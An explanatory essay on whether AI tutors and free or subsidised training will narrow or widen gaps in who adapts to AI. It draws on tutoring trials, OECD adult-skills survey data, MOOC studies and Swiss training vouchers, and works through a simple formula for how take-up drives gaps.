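# Will AI tutoring and reskilling tools widen or narrow gaps in who adapts to AI?

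## The claim that AI will democratise learning, and how to test it

An AI tutor is a program built on a large language model, which is software that learns from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. The tutor teaches through conversation by explaining topics, asking questions and responding to the learner's errors. Schools have tried AI tutors mainly in mathematics and reading, and some colleges are now trying them with adults who study for work. These adults may be reskilling (learning the skills of a different job) or upskilling (learning new skills for their current job).

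AI is one reason workers need to learn. In the essay *AI and the new inequality question*, Aghnia (2026), co-founder of a London college that sells AI courses, argues that jobs change through their tasks first, so a role can look stable on paper while software takes over its most valuable tasks. Workers can adapt by learning to use AI well in their job, keeping a job whose tasks have changed, or moving to comparable work after losing a job. These require very different amounts of learning. A few evenings of practice may be enough to use a chatbot competently at work, while a call-centre worker who wants to become a bookkeeper probably needs months and a certificate. A tool could therefore help many office workers write better prompts without helping people who have lost their jobs.

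### The hopeful case

The case for AI tutors begins with the fact that human tutoring works. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring raised students' performance by two standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are, and on a typical test about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. Researchers state effects in SDs to compare tests with different marking scales. A gain of 0.3 SD would lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and a gain of 2 SD to about the 98th. But giving every student a tutor was too expensive. Sal Khan, who founded the non-profit Khan Academy, proposed AI as a way round this in a talk that Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk* summarises. A year later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise, writing that children will have virtual tutors in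 any subject and any language. Axios' *An AI tutor for every kid* (2024) reports his promise alongside the doubts of people who work in educational technology.

Bloom's figure is too high to plan on. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an average effect of 0.42 SD, about a fifth of what Bloom reported. In programmes that served 1,000 pupils or more, the effect was 0.16 SD. That would still move an average pupil up about six percentile points, which the researchers regard as well worth having.

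Tutoring is also expensive. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) puts its cost in American schools at about $2,000 a pupil for intensive programmes and $1,200 for versions with larger groups or some software. Pupils who took part gained 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations in 2023–24. Few families or adults between jobs could afford this themselves.

Once a company has built an AI tutor, each extra learner costs it little more than the computing that the conversations use. Learners can also use it at eleven at night, after a shift. An adult who left school at sixteen can ask it for the fifth time how percentages work without a colleague overhearing, which may matter as much as a lower price to someone who remembers school as humiliating. Khan makes the moral argument in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, writing that access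 to a good education should not depend on where people live, what their family earns or whether they happen to find the right tutor. He told Edutopia, an education website, that he used to praise AI for being "infinitely patient" but now thinks a tutor should sometimes hold the student to account.

There is some evidence that AI can teach well. In a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested a model that Google had adapted for teaching (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*). Human tutors checked every message the model drafted and sent 76.4% of the drafts with at most one or two characters changed. Pupils tutored this way did at least as well as pupils who chatted with human tutors. But the trial was small, the product's makers ran it, and tutors supervised the model throughout, so it is better evidence that a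 model can write what a good tutor would write than that pupils learn from a model without supervision.

The hopeful case for adults rests mostly on an analogy with children. Kraft and colleagues excluded studies of adults and university students, and nearly three quarters of the estimates they pooled came from literacy tutoring in elementary schools. A seven-year-old learning to read and a warehouse worker learning spreadsheets may both benefit from someone who notices their mistakes, but the child also has a timetable and a teacher who expects them to attend, which the worker may not have.

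### Why a useful tool can widen a gap

AI tutors make tutoring cheaper, but learners still have to find time for it. Bhatt and colleagues found that pupils in 2023–24 received 631 to 2,287 minutes of tutoring over the year, compared with 2,030 to 4,940 minutes in the earlier programmes their schools had used as models. Money may explain part of the shortfall, but schools also reported too many competing demands on the school day, which free software would not remove. When districts moved the extra teaching to voluntary after-school and summer sessions, only a small share of the pupils in need came. Adults with jobs and children have even less spare time, and voluntary adult learning has mostly drawn people who already had education, skills and work.

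A tool can help everyone who uses it and still widen a gap if better-off people use it more or get more out of it. Ceci and Papierno (2005), in *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing*, observed that many programmes for young people widen existing gaps when they are open to every student, because advantaged students gain more. Social scientists use the term "Matthew effect", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, for the general pattern in which people with more education gain more from further chances to learn.

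On-demand human tutoring gives a recent example. Robinson, Bisht and Loeb (2025), in *The Inequity of Opt-in Educational Resources*, studied a school system that gave its students free access to online tutors. Only 19% ever logged in when the schools did nothing further to encourage them. Among students who had failed a class the figure was 12%, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, and students who were doing well were twice as likely to use the service. Robinson and colleagues concluded that resources of this kind may increase inequality. An AI tutor that waits for people to open it is a resource of this kind. (It may attract more people than a human stranger on a chat line does, since it spares them the embarrassment. Whether it does is something to find out.)

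AI tools may also fail to democratise learning if only some children have teachers to support them. Writing about low- and middle-income countries in *Learners in the Age of AI*, Weatherall (2026) reviews evidence that personalised software works best where teachers are closely involved, and warns of a divide between children who have AI with teachers and children who have AI alone. In that case, the gap would grow even if every child used the software for the same number of hours.

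### Four links and a formula

For a tool to leave a worker better off, four things have to happen, and a group can fall behind at any of them.

- Reach: the person knows about the tool and is able to open it. Some employers give staff approved AI tools, as Aghnia points out, and others block AI altogether.
- Use: the person actually works with it. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the elementary pupils who had an AI reading platform but no human helper never used it, although their schools had set aside time.
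- Learning: the person can do something afterwards that they could not do before. In an experiment with 318 university students, *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), the better-prepared students tended to question and check the AI's answers more, and to gain more from its help.
- Pay: an employer wants the skill, believes that the person has it and pays for it. Aghnia expects some employers to ask for more credentials as AI makes passable work cheap, which would hurt people who learned from a free tutor and have no certificate to show for it.

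For learning, we also need to distinguish between how well people do a task with AI (assisted performance) and how well they do it once the AI is gone (unassisted performance). When all workers have AI, it can make those with different levels of education perform more alike on a task, as in the experiment *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). Inequality can still persist or grow because some people adopt AI sooner and use it better.

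For any one tool, reach and use combine into a single number, the share of a group who use it. The average gain in the group is then that share multiplied by the effect on each user, provided that people who do not use the tool neither gain nor lose. So:

change in the gap = (share of the advantaged who use it × effect on them) − (share of the disadvantaged who use it × effect on them)

A positive result means the gap has widened. The "advantaged" group can be defined by any division of interest, such as graduates versus non-graduates, or people in secure jobs versus people out of work.

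To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a tool adds 0.3 SD to the skills of anyone who uses it. It reaches 80% of the advantaged group, and three quarters of those people use it, so 60% of the group are users. It reaches 50% of the disadvantaged group, and two in five of those people use it, so 20% are users. The average gain is 0.18 SD for the advantaged group and 0.06 SD for the disadvantaged group, so the gap grows by 0.12 SD. To keep the gap from growing, the tool would have to add 0.9 SD for each disadvantaged user, more than twice the average effect of human tutoring in the trials that Kraft and colleagues pooled. In general, if one group is three times as likely to use a tool, the other group's users must gain three times as much to keep the gap the same.

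| Invented case, 0.3 SD gain per user | Advantaged who use it | Disadvantaged who use it | Average gain, advantaged | Average gain, disadvantaged | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone may opt in | 60% | 20% | 0.18 SD | 0.06 SD | +0.12 SD |
| Timetabled for everyone | 90% | 90% | 0.27 SD | 0.27 SD | 0 |
| Timetabled for the disadvantaged only | 0% | 90% | 0 | 0.27 SD | −0.27 SD |
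| Timetabled for the disadvantaged, advantaged opt in elsewhere | 60% | 90% | 0.18 SD | 0.27 SD | −0.09 SD |

The widening comes from opt-in use, where each learner must choose to begin. Scheduling use during a class or work shift removes it, but equal use of an equally effective tool leaves the gap unchanged. A universal programme narrows the gap only if disadvantaged users gain more from the tool. If 90% of both groups took part, and the effect was 0.4 SD for disadvantaged users and 0.3 SD for advantaged ones, the gap would shrink by 0.09 SD. Enrolling only disadvantaged learners narrows it most, but the full 0.27 SD reduction assumes that nobody else finds a similar tool. That is a strong assumption for AI, which anyone with a phone can open, so the last row of the table is probably the more realistic version of a targeted programme.

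The pay gap can widen even when both groups use the tool and learn from it equally. Suppose 90% of each group use it and learn the same amount, but employers raise advantaged users' wages by 6% and disadvantaged users' wages by 3%. Average pay then rises by 5.4% in the advantaged group and 2.7% in the disadvantaged group, while the skills gap stays the same.

In the opt-in case both groups learn something, so the gap can widen while everyone gains. People disagree about how much that matters. Ceci and Papierno left open whether a widening gap conflicts with American interests, since the top students are "tomorrow's business and science leaders". For adapting to AI, how much the gap matters seems to depend on what a person has to do. A payroll clerk whose tasks have changed needs to be good enough at the new ones, so a small gain helps however much other people have learned. Someone who has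 lost a job and applies for one of a few openings competes with the other applicants, and can learn something but still become less likely to be hired if the others learned more.

### How to measure the terms

Comparing users with non-users gives the wrong answer about a tool's effect on its users, because the two groups may have differed from the start. In another invented example, there are 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged people, and the advantaged already score 0.5 SD higher on average. Sixty of the advantaged and twenty of the disadvantaged take up a tool that teaches nothing. Three quarters of the users are then advantaged, against one third of the non-users, so the users score about 0.2 SD higher even though the tool had no effect. Users may also differ in more than education. People who choose to start a course may have more free time, more confidence or a manager who encourages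 them, and researchers can rarely measure all such differences.

A randomised trial deals with this by offering the tool to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves later. Because chance alone decided who got the offer, the halves are alike on average in motivation and everything else, so a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the offer.

Some people who are offered a tool never use it, so there are two effects to report. The intention-to-treat effect is the average for everyone offered the tool, and the effect on participants is the average for those who used it. If 20% take up the offer and each gains 0.3 SD, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.06 SD. The formula uses the same multiplication, so the change in a gap is the intention-to-treat effect for the advantaged minus the one for the disadvantaged. Kraft and colleagues prioritised intention-to-treat estimates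 because policymakers want to know what a programme will do as people actually use it.

The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how a result sounds. In a trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) estimated a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year for pupils assigned to it, and 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. Khan chose to "anchor" on the 0.14 in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Both estimates are legitimate. The larger one is relevant to a learner who is sure to keep going, but it leaves out the people who did not, and they matter to a question about gaps.

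Trials can miss gaps in both who uses a tool and how much each group gains from it. When researchers schedule time for a tool, they set the share of people who use it, so the result gives little idea of how many would have used it unprompted. When they recruit volunteers, the trial leaves out the people least likely to sign up. The formula also needs a separate effect for each group, and the difference between two such effects is much harder to estimate than the average. If the groups are of equal size, a trial needs about four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely as the overall effect. Many trials are therefore large enough to show that a tool works but too small to show for whom it works best. In those trials, "no significant difference between richer and poorer learners" may only mean that the sample was too small to detect one.

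## Surveys of who takes part in adult learning

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the Survey of Adult Skills about every ten years. In the latest round, in 2022 and 2023, interviewers in 31 countries and economies questioned people aged 16 to 65 at home about their schooling, jobs and training, then gave them a computer-based test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving. The two main European surveys of adult learning have no such test, so only this one can compare the training of strong and weak readers. ChatGPT came out while the interviews were under way, so the results describe how adults learned just before they could turn to an AI tutor.

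Adults at Level 1 in literacy can find a piece of information on a page and understand a short text, but they struggle with longer texts that contain distracting information. Those at Level 4 can read long, dense documents, draw inferences from them and judge their sources. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* (2026) puts 31% of adults at or below Level 1 in literacy, numeracy or both.

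The OECD's *Where, what and how are adults learning?* (2025) defines job-related learning as education or training that people take to gain skills for a current or future job. The definition covers formal courses, which last at least a semester and lead to a recognised qualification, and non-formal ones such as workshops, webinars and private lessons. It excludes informal learning, such as learning from colleagues. It would therefore probably exclude evenings spent practising with a chatbot, though it would include an hour of fire-safety training.

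Much of the learning the survey counts is closer to an hour of fire-safety training than to retraining for a new job. Of the non-formal courses, 42% last a day or less and another 40% last between a day and a week. Only 4% last longer than a month, so few would prepare a call-centre worker to become a bookkeeper. Health and safety is the most common subject, at 18%, and only about 1% of courses teach mainly reading or arithmetic.

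### How large the gaps are

On average across OECD countries, 40% of adults aged 25 to 65 took part in job-related learning in the year before their interview. According to the OECD's *Who is missing out?* (2025), the rate was 23% among adults with the lowest literacy (Level 1 or below) and 61% among those with the highest (Level 4 or above). People with a university degree or other tertiary qualification were 35 percentage points more likely to take part than people who had not finished upper secondary school, and 19 points more likely than people who had finished it and gone no further. Men and women took part at equal rates.

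If adults took up an AI tutor in the same proportions as they now take up courses, the gap formula implies that the tutor would have to help each weak reader who used it about 2.7 times as much as each strong reader who did (61 ÷ 23) to keep the gap from growing. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other groups.

| Comparison | More likely to take part | Less likely to take part | Participation gap | Times as large the effect on the second group must be |
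|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest literacy | 61% | 23% | 38 points | 2.7 |
| A parent with a tertiary qualification, and neither parent with upper secondary | 52% | 28% | 24 points | 1.9 |
| Highest-paid and lowest-paid quarter of workers | 58% | 34% | 24 points | 1.7 |
| Aged 25–34 and aged 55–65 | 51% | 26% | 25 points | 2.0 |
| Employed and unemployed | 43% | 36% | 7 points | 1.2 |
| Employed and outside the labour force | 43% | 14% | 29 points | 3.1 |

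Adults may not take up an AI tutor in the way they take up courses, so surveys of AI use are the place to look for evidence on tutors.

Other OECD reports give different numbers from the same survey. *To what extent do adults participate in education and training?* has 26% for the lowest literacy levels and 70% for the highest, because it includes courses that people take for reasons other than work. It also stops at age 64. The gap on this measure is 44 points instead of 38, but 70 ÷ 26 is also about 2.7, so the formula gives about the same result with either definition. *How learning evolves across the life course*, a chapter of the OECD's *Skills Outlook 2025*, reports 61% for people with at least a bachelor's degree and 19% for those without upper secondary education. Those figures cover all non-formal courses among people aged 30 to 65, and the 61% matches the literacy figure only by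 coincidence. From here on, participation rates are the job-related ones for ages 25 to 65 unless stated otherwise.

Unemployed adults were slightly less likely than employed adults to train, but they may be more likely to have had substantial training. Among people who took non-formal courses, 38% of the unemployed took one that lasted more than a week, compared with 15% of the employed.

The rows of the table also overlap, since people with educated parents tend to have more education themselves, and better jobs. When the OECD compared people of similar age, education, family background and pay, workers in elementary occupations (such as cleaners and kitchen assistants) were still 22 points less likely to train than workers in skilled ones, compared with 34 points before the adjustment. The gap between graduates and people without upper secondary education shrank from 35 points to 14, and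 the gap by parents' education shrank from 23 points to under 4. A person's job therefore seems to matter more than anything else the survey measures. But all these characteristics together account for only about 13% of the variation in who trains.

### Why some adults train and others do not

The survey is cross-sectional, meaning it interviews each person once, so it shows who trains better than it shows why. The data would look the same whether a cleaner took no courses because her employer offers none, because she sees no use for one in her job, or because the trouble with reading that kept her out of other jobs also puts her off classrooms.

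The same problem arises in measuring the benefits of training. The OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* (2025) finds that people who trained earned 17% more than those who did not, and 7% more after adjustment for age, education, occupation and industry. The OECD does not treat the link as causal. Training may have raised their pay, or firms may have trained people they already paid well. The explanations below rest on similarly indirect evidence, and some are better supported than others.

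**Employers provide most training and choose whom to train.** They help pay for 65% of non-formal job-related courses, and 74% of these courses take place in paid working hours. Across countries, a 10-point higher share of learners with employer support is associated with a 7-point higher share of adults who take part. Finance, utilities and the public sector train around 60% of their workers a year, more than twice the rate in farming and hospitality.

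Firms have reasons not to train workers with weak basic skills. The OECD's *What can policy do to support adults with low foundational skills?* (2026) notes that many firms do not know which of their workers struggle with reading or numbers. A firm pays for the training at once, but the benefits come slowly and may go to a competitor that hires the worker away. Small firms pay more per worker and often have nobody responsible for organising training.

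A free AI tutor would spare a small firm the course fee and the trouble of finding a provider, and workers could use it without asking permission. But an employer who sends someone on a course also gives them paid hours and a reason to turn up. A firm that sees little return from training its cleaners will probably not give them two paid hours a week to use a chatbot either.

**Some jobs reward learning more than others.** An accountant has to follow changes in tax law, while a kitchen assistant isn't expected to study. The OECD adds that people in simple jobs get little sign that their reading or arithmetic is weak, because they rarely need either at work. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the job and how much from the employer, since the firms that need skills are also the ones that pay for training. Both explanations fit the finding that occupation is the strongest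 predictor of who takes part.

Among adults who train, those from disadvantaged backgrounds are more likely to take courses on operating machinery or following security procedures, according to the OECD, while those from advantaged backgrounds take more courses in project management, foreign languages and working with numbers. People in low-status jobs are also about one and a half times as likely as others to say they trained because they had to. Equal participation would therefore not close the gap in what people learn. A kitchen assistant could ask an AI tutor about project management as easily as about food hygiene, a real advantage over a course her employer picks. But the tutor cannot give her a project to manage, and people who don't expect to benefit from a skill have little reason to spend evenings learning it.

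AI might change this by changing people's jobs. In the survey, 66% of workers who had seen big changes in the computer systems they used at work said their employer had paid for training to help them adapt. A free tutor would probably be most useful to the remaining third, who had a reason to learn but no help from their employer.

**Early schooling builds the habit of learning and the confidence to continue.** People who did well at school go on learning, a pattern known as the Matthew effect. Skill matters even among people with the same qualifications. Among graduates, 74% of those with the highest problem-solving scores took part in some kind of learning, job-related or not, compared with 42% of those with the lowest. People who read more in daily life also take part more. The OECD reports that 44% of graduates who seldom read took part, compared with 42% of keen readers who never finished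 upper secondary school, which suggests that the reading habit makes up for much of the missing education.

Evidence on how literacy gaps change with age partly fits this account. Using tests of the same generation at different ages, the OECD traced the literacy gap between people born around 1990 with and without a tertiary-educated parent. It was 0.57 SD at age 10, 0.34 SD in adolescence and 0.47 SD in young adulthood. The gap narrowed during compulsory schooling and widened once further learning depended on choice and admission. But adult courses seem to have little to do with the widening. Among adults with similar qualifications, those with a tertiary-educated parent score 0.13 SD higher in literacy, and adjusting for participation in adult courses lowers this only to 0.12 SD. Differences in qualifications explain far more of the gap. The small role of adult courses is unsurprising if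 most last a few days and hardly any teach reading, but it means that sending more people on courses of this kind would do little for their basic skills.

The OECD lists bad memories of school and low confidence among the reasons low-skilled adults stay away from adult learning, and the privacy of an AI tutor may help with both. But most AI tutors explain things in paragraphs of text, and a screen full of explanation is the kind of longer text with distracting information that adults at Level 1 struggle to read. A spoken tutor might avoid this problem.

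**Time and cost keep some adults from taking courses.** Of all adults, 24% wanted to take a course, or another one, but could not. For 48% of them, the main reason was lack of time because of work or family. Cost was the main reason for 13%, and 14% found nothing suitable, lacked the required background or could not manage the time or place.

Suppose a free AI tutor removed every obstacle of cost, suitability, prerequisites, time and place. One of these is the main obstacle for 27% of the people who face any, so by a rough estimate the tutor would let 6 or 7 in every hundred adults learn what they wanted, though some of them already take other courses. Educated people would be over-represented in this group, since the OECD finds that 30% of graduates report an obstacle, compared with 15% of people who did not finish upper secondary school. If the mix of obstacles were the same at both levels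 of education, the tutor would help about 8% of graduates and 4% of the least educated, and the gap would widen by 4 points. Cost probably weighs more heavily on the least educated. But even if the tutor helped half of the least educated people who report an obstacle, that would be only 7.5% of the least educated, still a slightly smaller share than among graduates.

The OECD reads the same figures as showing that obstacles affect the least educated most, because they are half as likely as graduates to report one but only a third as likely to train. That is true relative to the number who train, but the gap formula depends on how many people in each group an easier route would bring in, and more of those people are graduates. A tutor that people can use for ten minutes on a bus may also ease the lack of time a little, but the people who report that obstacle are again disproportionately educated.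 Evaluations of subsidies and free courses test the effect of price more directly than people's own accounts of what stopped them.

### The half who did not want to train

Obstacles of this kind affect only people who wanted to learn. About half of all adults neither took part in non-formal job-related learning nor wanted to. Educated people report more barriers because they are more likely to have looked for a course and found that it cost too much or clashed with a shift.

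Why this half of adults wanted no course is probably the most important uncertainty in the survey for anyone who hopes that AI will democratise learning. In the *Skills Outlook* chapter, 84% of people aged 30 to 65 who had taken no non-formal course said there was none they had wanted to take. The OECD notes that this answer can mean a lack of interest or a low opinion of the courses on offer. A warehouse worker who has only seen dull compulsory courses might say he wanted none, yet still enjoy an AI tutor that started from a problem he had. Such a tutor could draw in people whom no course has reached. But if he believes that he reads well enough, or that no employer will pay him more for reading better, he has little reason to use even a free tutor.

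The OECD leans towards the less hopeful view for adults with the weakest skills, many of whom do not recognise that they have a gap to close. It reports that publicity campaigns about learning opportunities have consistently failed to reach them. A tool that spreads by publicity and word of mouth may also fail to reach them. The finding is weaker evidence about a tool that people already use for other purposes, such as writing a letter to a landlord, and could start learning from.

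Of the four explanations, employers' choices and the demands of the job have the most support, because occupation still strongly predicts training among people with similar schooling and pay. Early schooling also matters, but much of its influence seems to come through the jobs it leads to. Cost, the obstacle that a free tool removes most completely, has the least support as a general explanation.

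### Narrower gaps, and two countries where they are small

Gaps have narrowed since the first round of the survey, held in 2012 in most countries. The participation gap by education shrank by 8 points on average, and the gap by parents' education by 4, mostly because educated adults trained less. In Korea, the gap by education narrowed by more than 30 points while participation among all adults fell by 26 points, to 13%. In England, the gap by education widened by 7 points. When a gap closes because graduates train less, low-paid workers gain no skills, although they may benefit a little if they compete with those graduates for the same jobs.

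Part of the decline may come from a change in the survey's questions. The first round had several detailed questions about different kinds of training, and the second replaced them with a single one, which may have led people to forget short courses. The OECD therefore advises extreme caution with trends in non-formal learning. Another survey, which covers the European Union and includes learning for personal reasons, shows participation rising from 40% to 47% over the past decade.

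Comparisons between countries in the same round do not have this problem, and they show that large gaps are not inevitable. In Norway, 57% of the lowest-paid quarter of workers took part in job-related learning, only 8 points fewer than the highest-paid quarter. If take-up of a tool followed that pattern, the tool would need to help low-paid users only about 1.1 times as much as high-paid users to keep the gap from growing, compared with 1.7 times if take-up followed the OECD average. Norway, Sweden and Estonia are the only countries where more than 30% of adults without upper secondary education take part. In Norway and Sweden, more than 40% of workers in elementary occupations train each year, compared with 30% of semi-skilled manual workers in the average OECD country. Elementary work such as cleaning therefore does not in itself rule out training, which suggests that employers and institutions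 have some choice over who gets it. In Chile and Portugal, by contrast, the gap in participation between the strongest and weakest readers exceeds 50 points.

A single round of interviews cannot show how Norway and Sweden achieved these results or whether another country could do the same. Only 17% of adults in Norway and 15% in Sweden have weak basic skills, compared with an OECD average of 31%, so the schooling they received decades earlier may be part of the explanation.

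Norway's record of equality in adult learning applies to people who have jobs. The participation gap between employed and unemployed adults there is more than 20 percentage points, among the largest in the survey. The gap is much smaller in Austria and Switzerland, which put more emphasis on training the unemployed. Those two countries are probably the better model for workers whose jobs have disappeared.

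## What happened when earlier learning was made free or cheap

If price were the main barrier to learning for less educated people, free courses should have drawn them in. Enthusiasts have made similar predictions for nearly a century. Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education*, quote a claim from the 1930s that "with radio the underprivileged school becomes the privileged", and a similar one about television from the 1960s. Researchers could rarely find out who listened to those broadcasts. They know much more about who used free online courses, training vouchers and online tutoring, and have tested some of these in randomised trials.

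### Free online courses from famous universities

Massive open online courses (MOOCs) are courses that anyone can join, usually without paying or applying. Harvard and MIT offered 68 of them between 2012 and 2014 and attracted about a million people. Hansen and Reich studied the 164,198 participants in the United States who were aged 13 to 69 and gave a usable address. They did not know these people's incomes, so they matched each address to census figures on income and schooling for a neighbourhood of about 1,500 people.

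The average participant lived in a neighbourhood with a median household income of $69,641, about $12,000 above the national average. An extra $20,000 in neighbourhood income raised the odds that a resident took part by 27%, and an extra year of average schooling raised them by 69%. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For something as rare as joining a Harvard course, a 69% rise in the odds means a person is about 1.7 times as likely to join.)

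Most of the gap came from who joined, and neighbourhood mattered much less after that. A one-standard-deviation increase in neighbourhood education, about 1.3 years of schooling, nearly doubled the odds of joining a course but raised participants' odds of earning a certificate by only 7%. Teenagers were an exception. Those with a college-educated parent had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate as others of the same age in the same course.

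The small difference among adults who joined is less reassuring than it looks. Someone from a poor neighbourhood who enrols in an MIT course probably has more schooling or determination than most of their neighbours, and most people who signed up for MOOCs already had a degree. We therefore can't infer much from the completion figures about how a typical kitchen assistant would do.

Hansen and Reich did not measure what people learned, and they had no comparison group without MOOCs. They think their findings fit a "rising tide", in which everyone gains but the gap grows, better than a closing gap. Their example of the television programme *Sesame Street* suggests caution about predicting from take-up alone. Early research found that advantaged children watched more of it and learned at least as much from it, but a later study found that it had narrowed the gap in school readiness.

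### Attempts to close the gap between countries

More than 25 million people enrolled in massive open online courses (MOOCs) between 2012 and 2015, 39% of them from less developed countries, according to *Closing global achievement gaps in MOOCs* (Kizilcec, Saltarelli and colleagues, 2017). But educated and affluent people enrolled and finished at higher rates in every country, and learners in less developed countries finished less often than learners elsewhere.

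Kizilcec and colleagues suspected that some of these learners stopped because they feared being looked down on as outsiders. They tested two short exercises at the start of a course. One asked learners to write about how the course served their most important values, and the other aimed to give them a sense of belonging (MIT News, *Small interventions, big effects*). The first trial had 2,286 learners in a Stanford computer science course, and the second had 1,165 in a Harvard public policy course. Stanford News (2017) reports that both exercises roughly doubled persistence among learners in less developed countries. The writing exercise raised their completion rate from 17% to 41%, above everyone else's.

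The writing exercises took only a few minutes, so they looked like a cheap way to make free courses fair. But only about 370 learners in the Stanford course, 16% of the total, lived in less developed countries, and they were split among the two exercises and a control group.

Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues then tested the same kind of exercise on a far larger scale, with a quarter of a million students in 247 courses over two and a half years (*Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, 2020). They had expected medium to large effects, but found that effects can shrink roughly tenfold when such exercises spread across many courses. Planning exercises raised activity for a few weeks but did not change how many students finished. In one set of earlier trials, planning prompts had raised completion by 29% among committed students, according to the review *Digital Choice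 Architecture in Medical Education*.

The exercise about values still helped learners in less developed countries, but only in courses where they were already finishing much less often than others. Harvard Gazette's *In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade* (2020) reports a gain of almost 3 percent in those courses and the opposite effect in some courses without such a gap. Machine learning did little to help predict which courses would have a gap. Kizilcec and colleagues concluded that supporting diverse students would take more than light-touch interventions. Early results from an AI tutor tested in one or two courses may likewise not hold in others.

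### Vouchers for adult courses in Switzerland

A free Harvard course suits only some people. Vouchers test the effect of price more directly because recipients can choose the course. In January 2006 the Swiss statistical office posted vouchers worth 200, 750 or 1,500 francs (a franc was then roughly a dollar) to 2,437 randomly selected adults aged 20 to 60. They could use the vouchers for any course that started by July. The letter presented the voucher as a reward for answering the national labour force survey. Neither the recipients nor the control group, made up of other survey respondents, knew they were in an experiment, so nobody signed up to please the researchers.

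*Money Matters* (Messer and Wolter, 2009) reports that 18.4% of recipients used their training vouchers. Among people with only compulsory schooling, 9.5% did, compared with 21.1% of university graduates. Recipients used 12.6% of the 200-franc vouchers and a higher share of the larger ones, but they used 1,500-franc vouchers no more often than 750-franc ones. Half of the voucher letters also offered free advice by telephone, which made no difference.

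Even so, price mattered more than people's own accounts of their obstacles suggest. In the OECD survey, cost was the main obstacle for only about 3% of adults. Messer and Wolter estimate that the vouchers raised the share of people taking a course with a fee from about 34% to 40%. In *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market* (2011), Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues found a rise of 12 points among those who stayed in the survey for another year. The OECD and Swiss results are only roughly comparable, since the vouchers also paid for leisure courses, although only a tenth of users chose one. A voucher is also more than a lower price because, unlike a free website, it is money that people lose if they don't use it before July.

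Schwerdt and colleagues also looked at hourly pay in the following year. The table shows their results by education level. The second column counts courses that people paid for themselves, including those they paid for with the voucher.

| Highest education | Rise in self-financed courses caused by the voucher | Effect on pay of being sent a voucher | Pay of course-takers compared with similar people who took none |
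|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory schooling | 6.9 points | −2.5% | +6.9% |
| Vocational training | 11.5 points | +1.5% | +2.5% |
| University entrance diploma | 15.4 points | +0.7% | +2.8% |
| Non-academic tertiary | 17.6 points | −2.7% | −0.4% |
| University | 14.5 points | −1.9% | −1.3% |

Schwerdt and colleagues conclude that people with little education are the most likely to benefit from adult courses and the least likely to use a voucher. The second claim is well supported. The first rests mostly on the last column, which compares people who chose to take a course with people who did not, and so is not a randomised comparison. Their own results show how misleading this can be. In the whole sample, course-takers earned 6.8% more than others of the same age, sex and nationality. The difference fell to 1.5% after adjustment for factors such as education and earlier pay, and the randomised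 estimate was about −1%. None of the effects in the third column is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimate for the least educated is negative.

On average, the vouchers had no measurable effect on pay or employment a year later. The results rule out an average pay gain of more than about 1% among recipients. But the voucher led only about one recipient in nine to take a course they would not otherwise have paid for. The data are therefore still consistent with a gain of up to about 9% for these people, which would be a large return on courses that averaged 42 hours.

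### Did the vouchers widen the gap?

The two papers on this experiment differ on whether the vouchers narrowed the gap in course-taking between graduates and the least educated. Messer and Wolter compared the number of vouchers redeemed with the number of extra course-takers, and estimated that about 60% of redeemed vouchers paid for courses people would have taken anyway. The share was 91.4% among graduates and a little over a third among people with only compulsory schooling. Multiplying the remaining shares by the redemption rates implies that the vouchers brought about 6 in every 100 of the least educated into a course, and about 2 in every 100 graduates, which would have narrowed the gap by about 4 points. In the table, by contrast, the vouchers raised course-taking by 6.9 points among the least educated and 14.5 among graduates, widening the gap by nearly 8 points.

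The papers agree about the least educated but disagree about graduates, probably in large part because they counted different courses. Messer and Wolter counted any course with a fee, including those an employer paid for, while Schwerdt and colleagues counted only courses that people financed themselves. If a graduate used the voucher for a course her firm would otherwise have paid for, Schwerdt and colleagues would count a gain and Messer and Wolter would count no change. The 2012 journal version of the study, *The Impact of an Adult Education Voucher Program*, reports that the vouchers seemed to crowd out training paid for by firms. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement, because only about 50 graduates redeemed a voucher.

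The first count seems better for a question about who learns, since a course teaches the same things whoever pays for it. By that count, the vouchers were a poor use of public money but did not harm equality. A government that sends vouchers to everyone will spend much of the money on courses that graduates already planned to take. Running an AI tutor for people who would have learned anyway costs much less, so this waste is a weaker objection to AI tutors. The larger problem is that more than 90% of the least educated people did not use their vouchers, even though the money was free and they could choose the course.

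### Standing accounts in France and Singapore

France and Singapore have permanent training subsidies. In 2019 France switched its personal training account, the *compte personnel de formation*, from hours to euros. Most workers received €500 a year, and those without a basic vocational qualification received €800. They could book a course through a phone app without asking their employer. Singapore gave every citizen aged 25 or over a SkillsFuture Credit of S$500 in 2016, and in 2024 added S$4,000 for those aged 40 and over.

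Both designs address problems found in the surveys. Workers whose employers do not train them get their own money for training, and the French account gives more to people with fewer qualifications. The extra money alone may do little to bring new people in, since doubling a Swiss voucher from 750 to 1,500 francs did not. It may matter more for people who have already decided to learn, because it buys the longer course that someone changing occupation needs.

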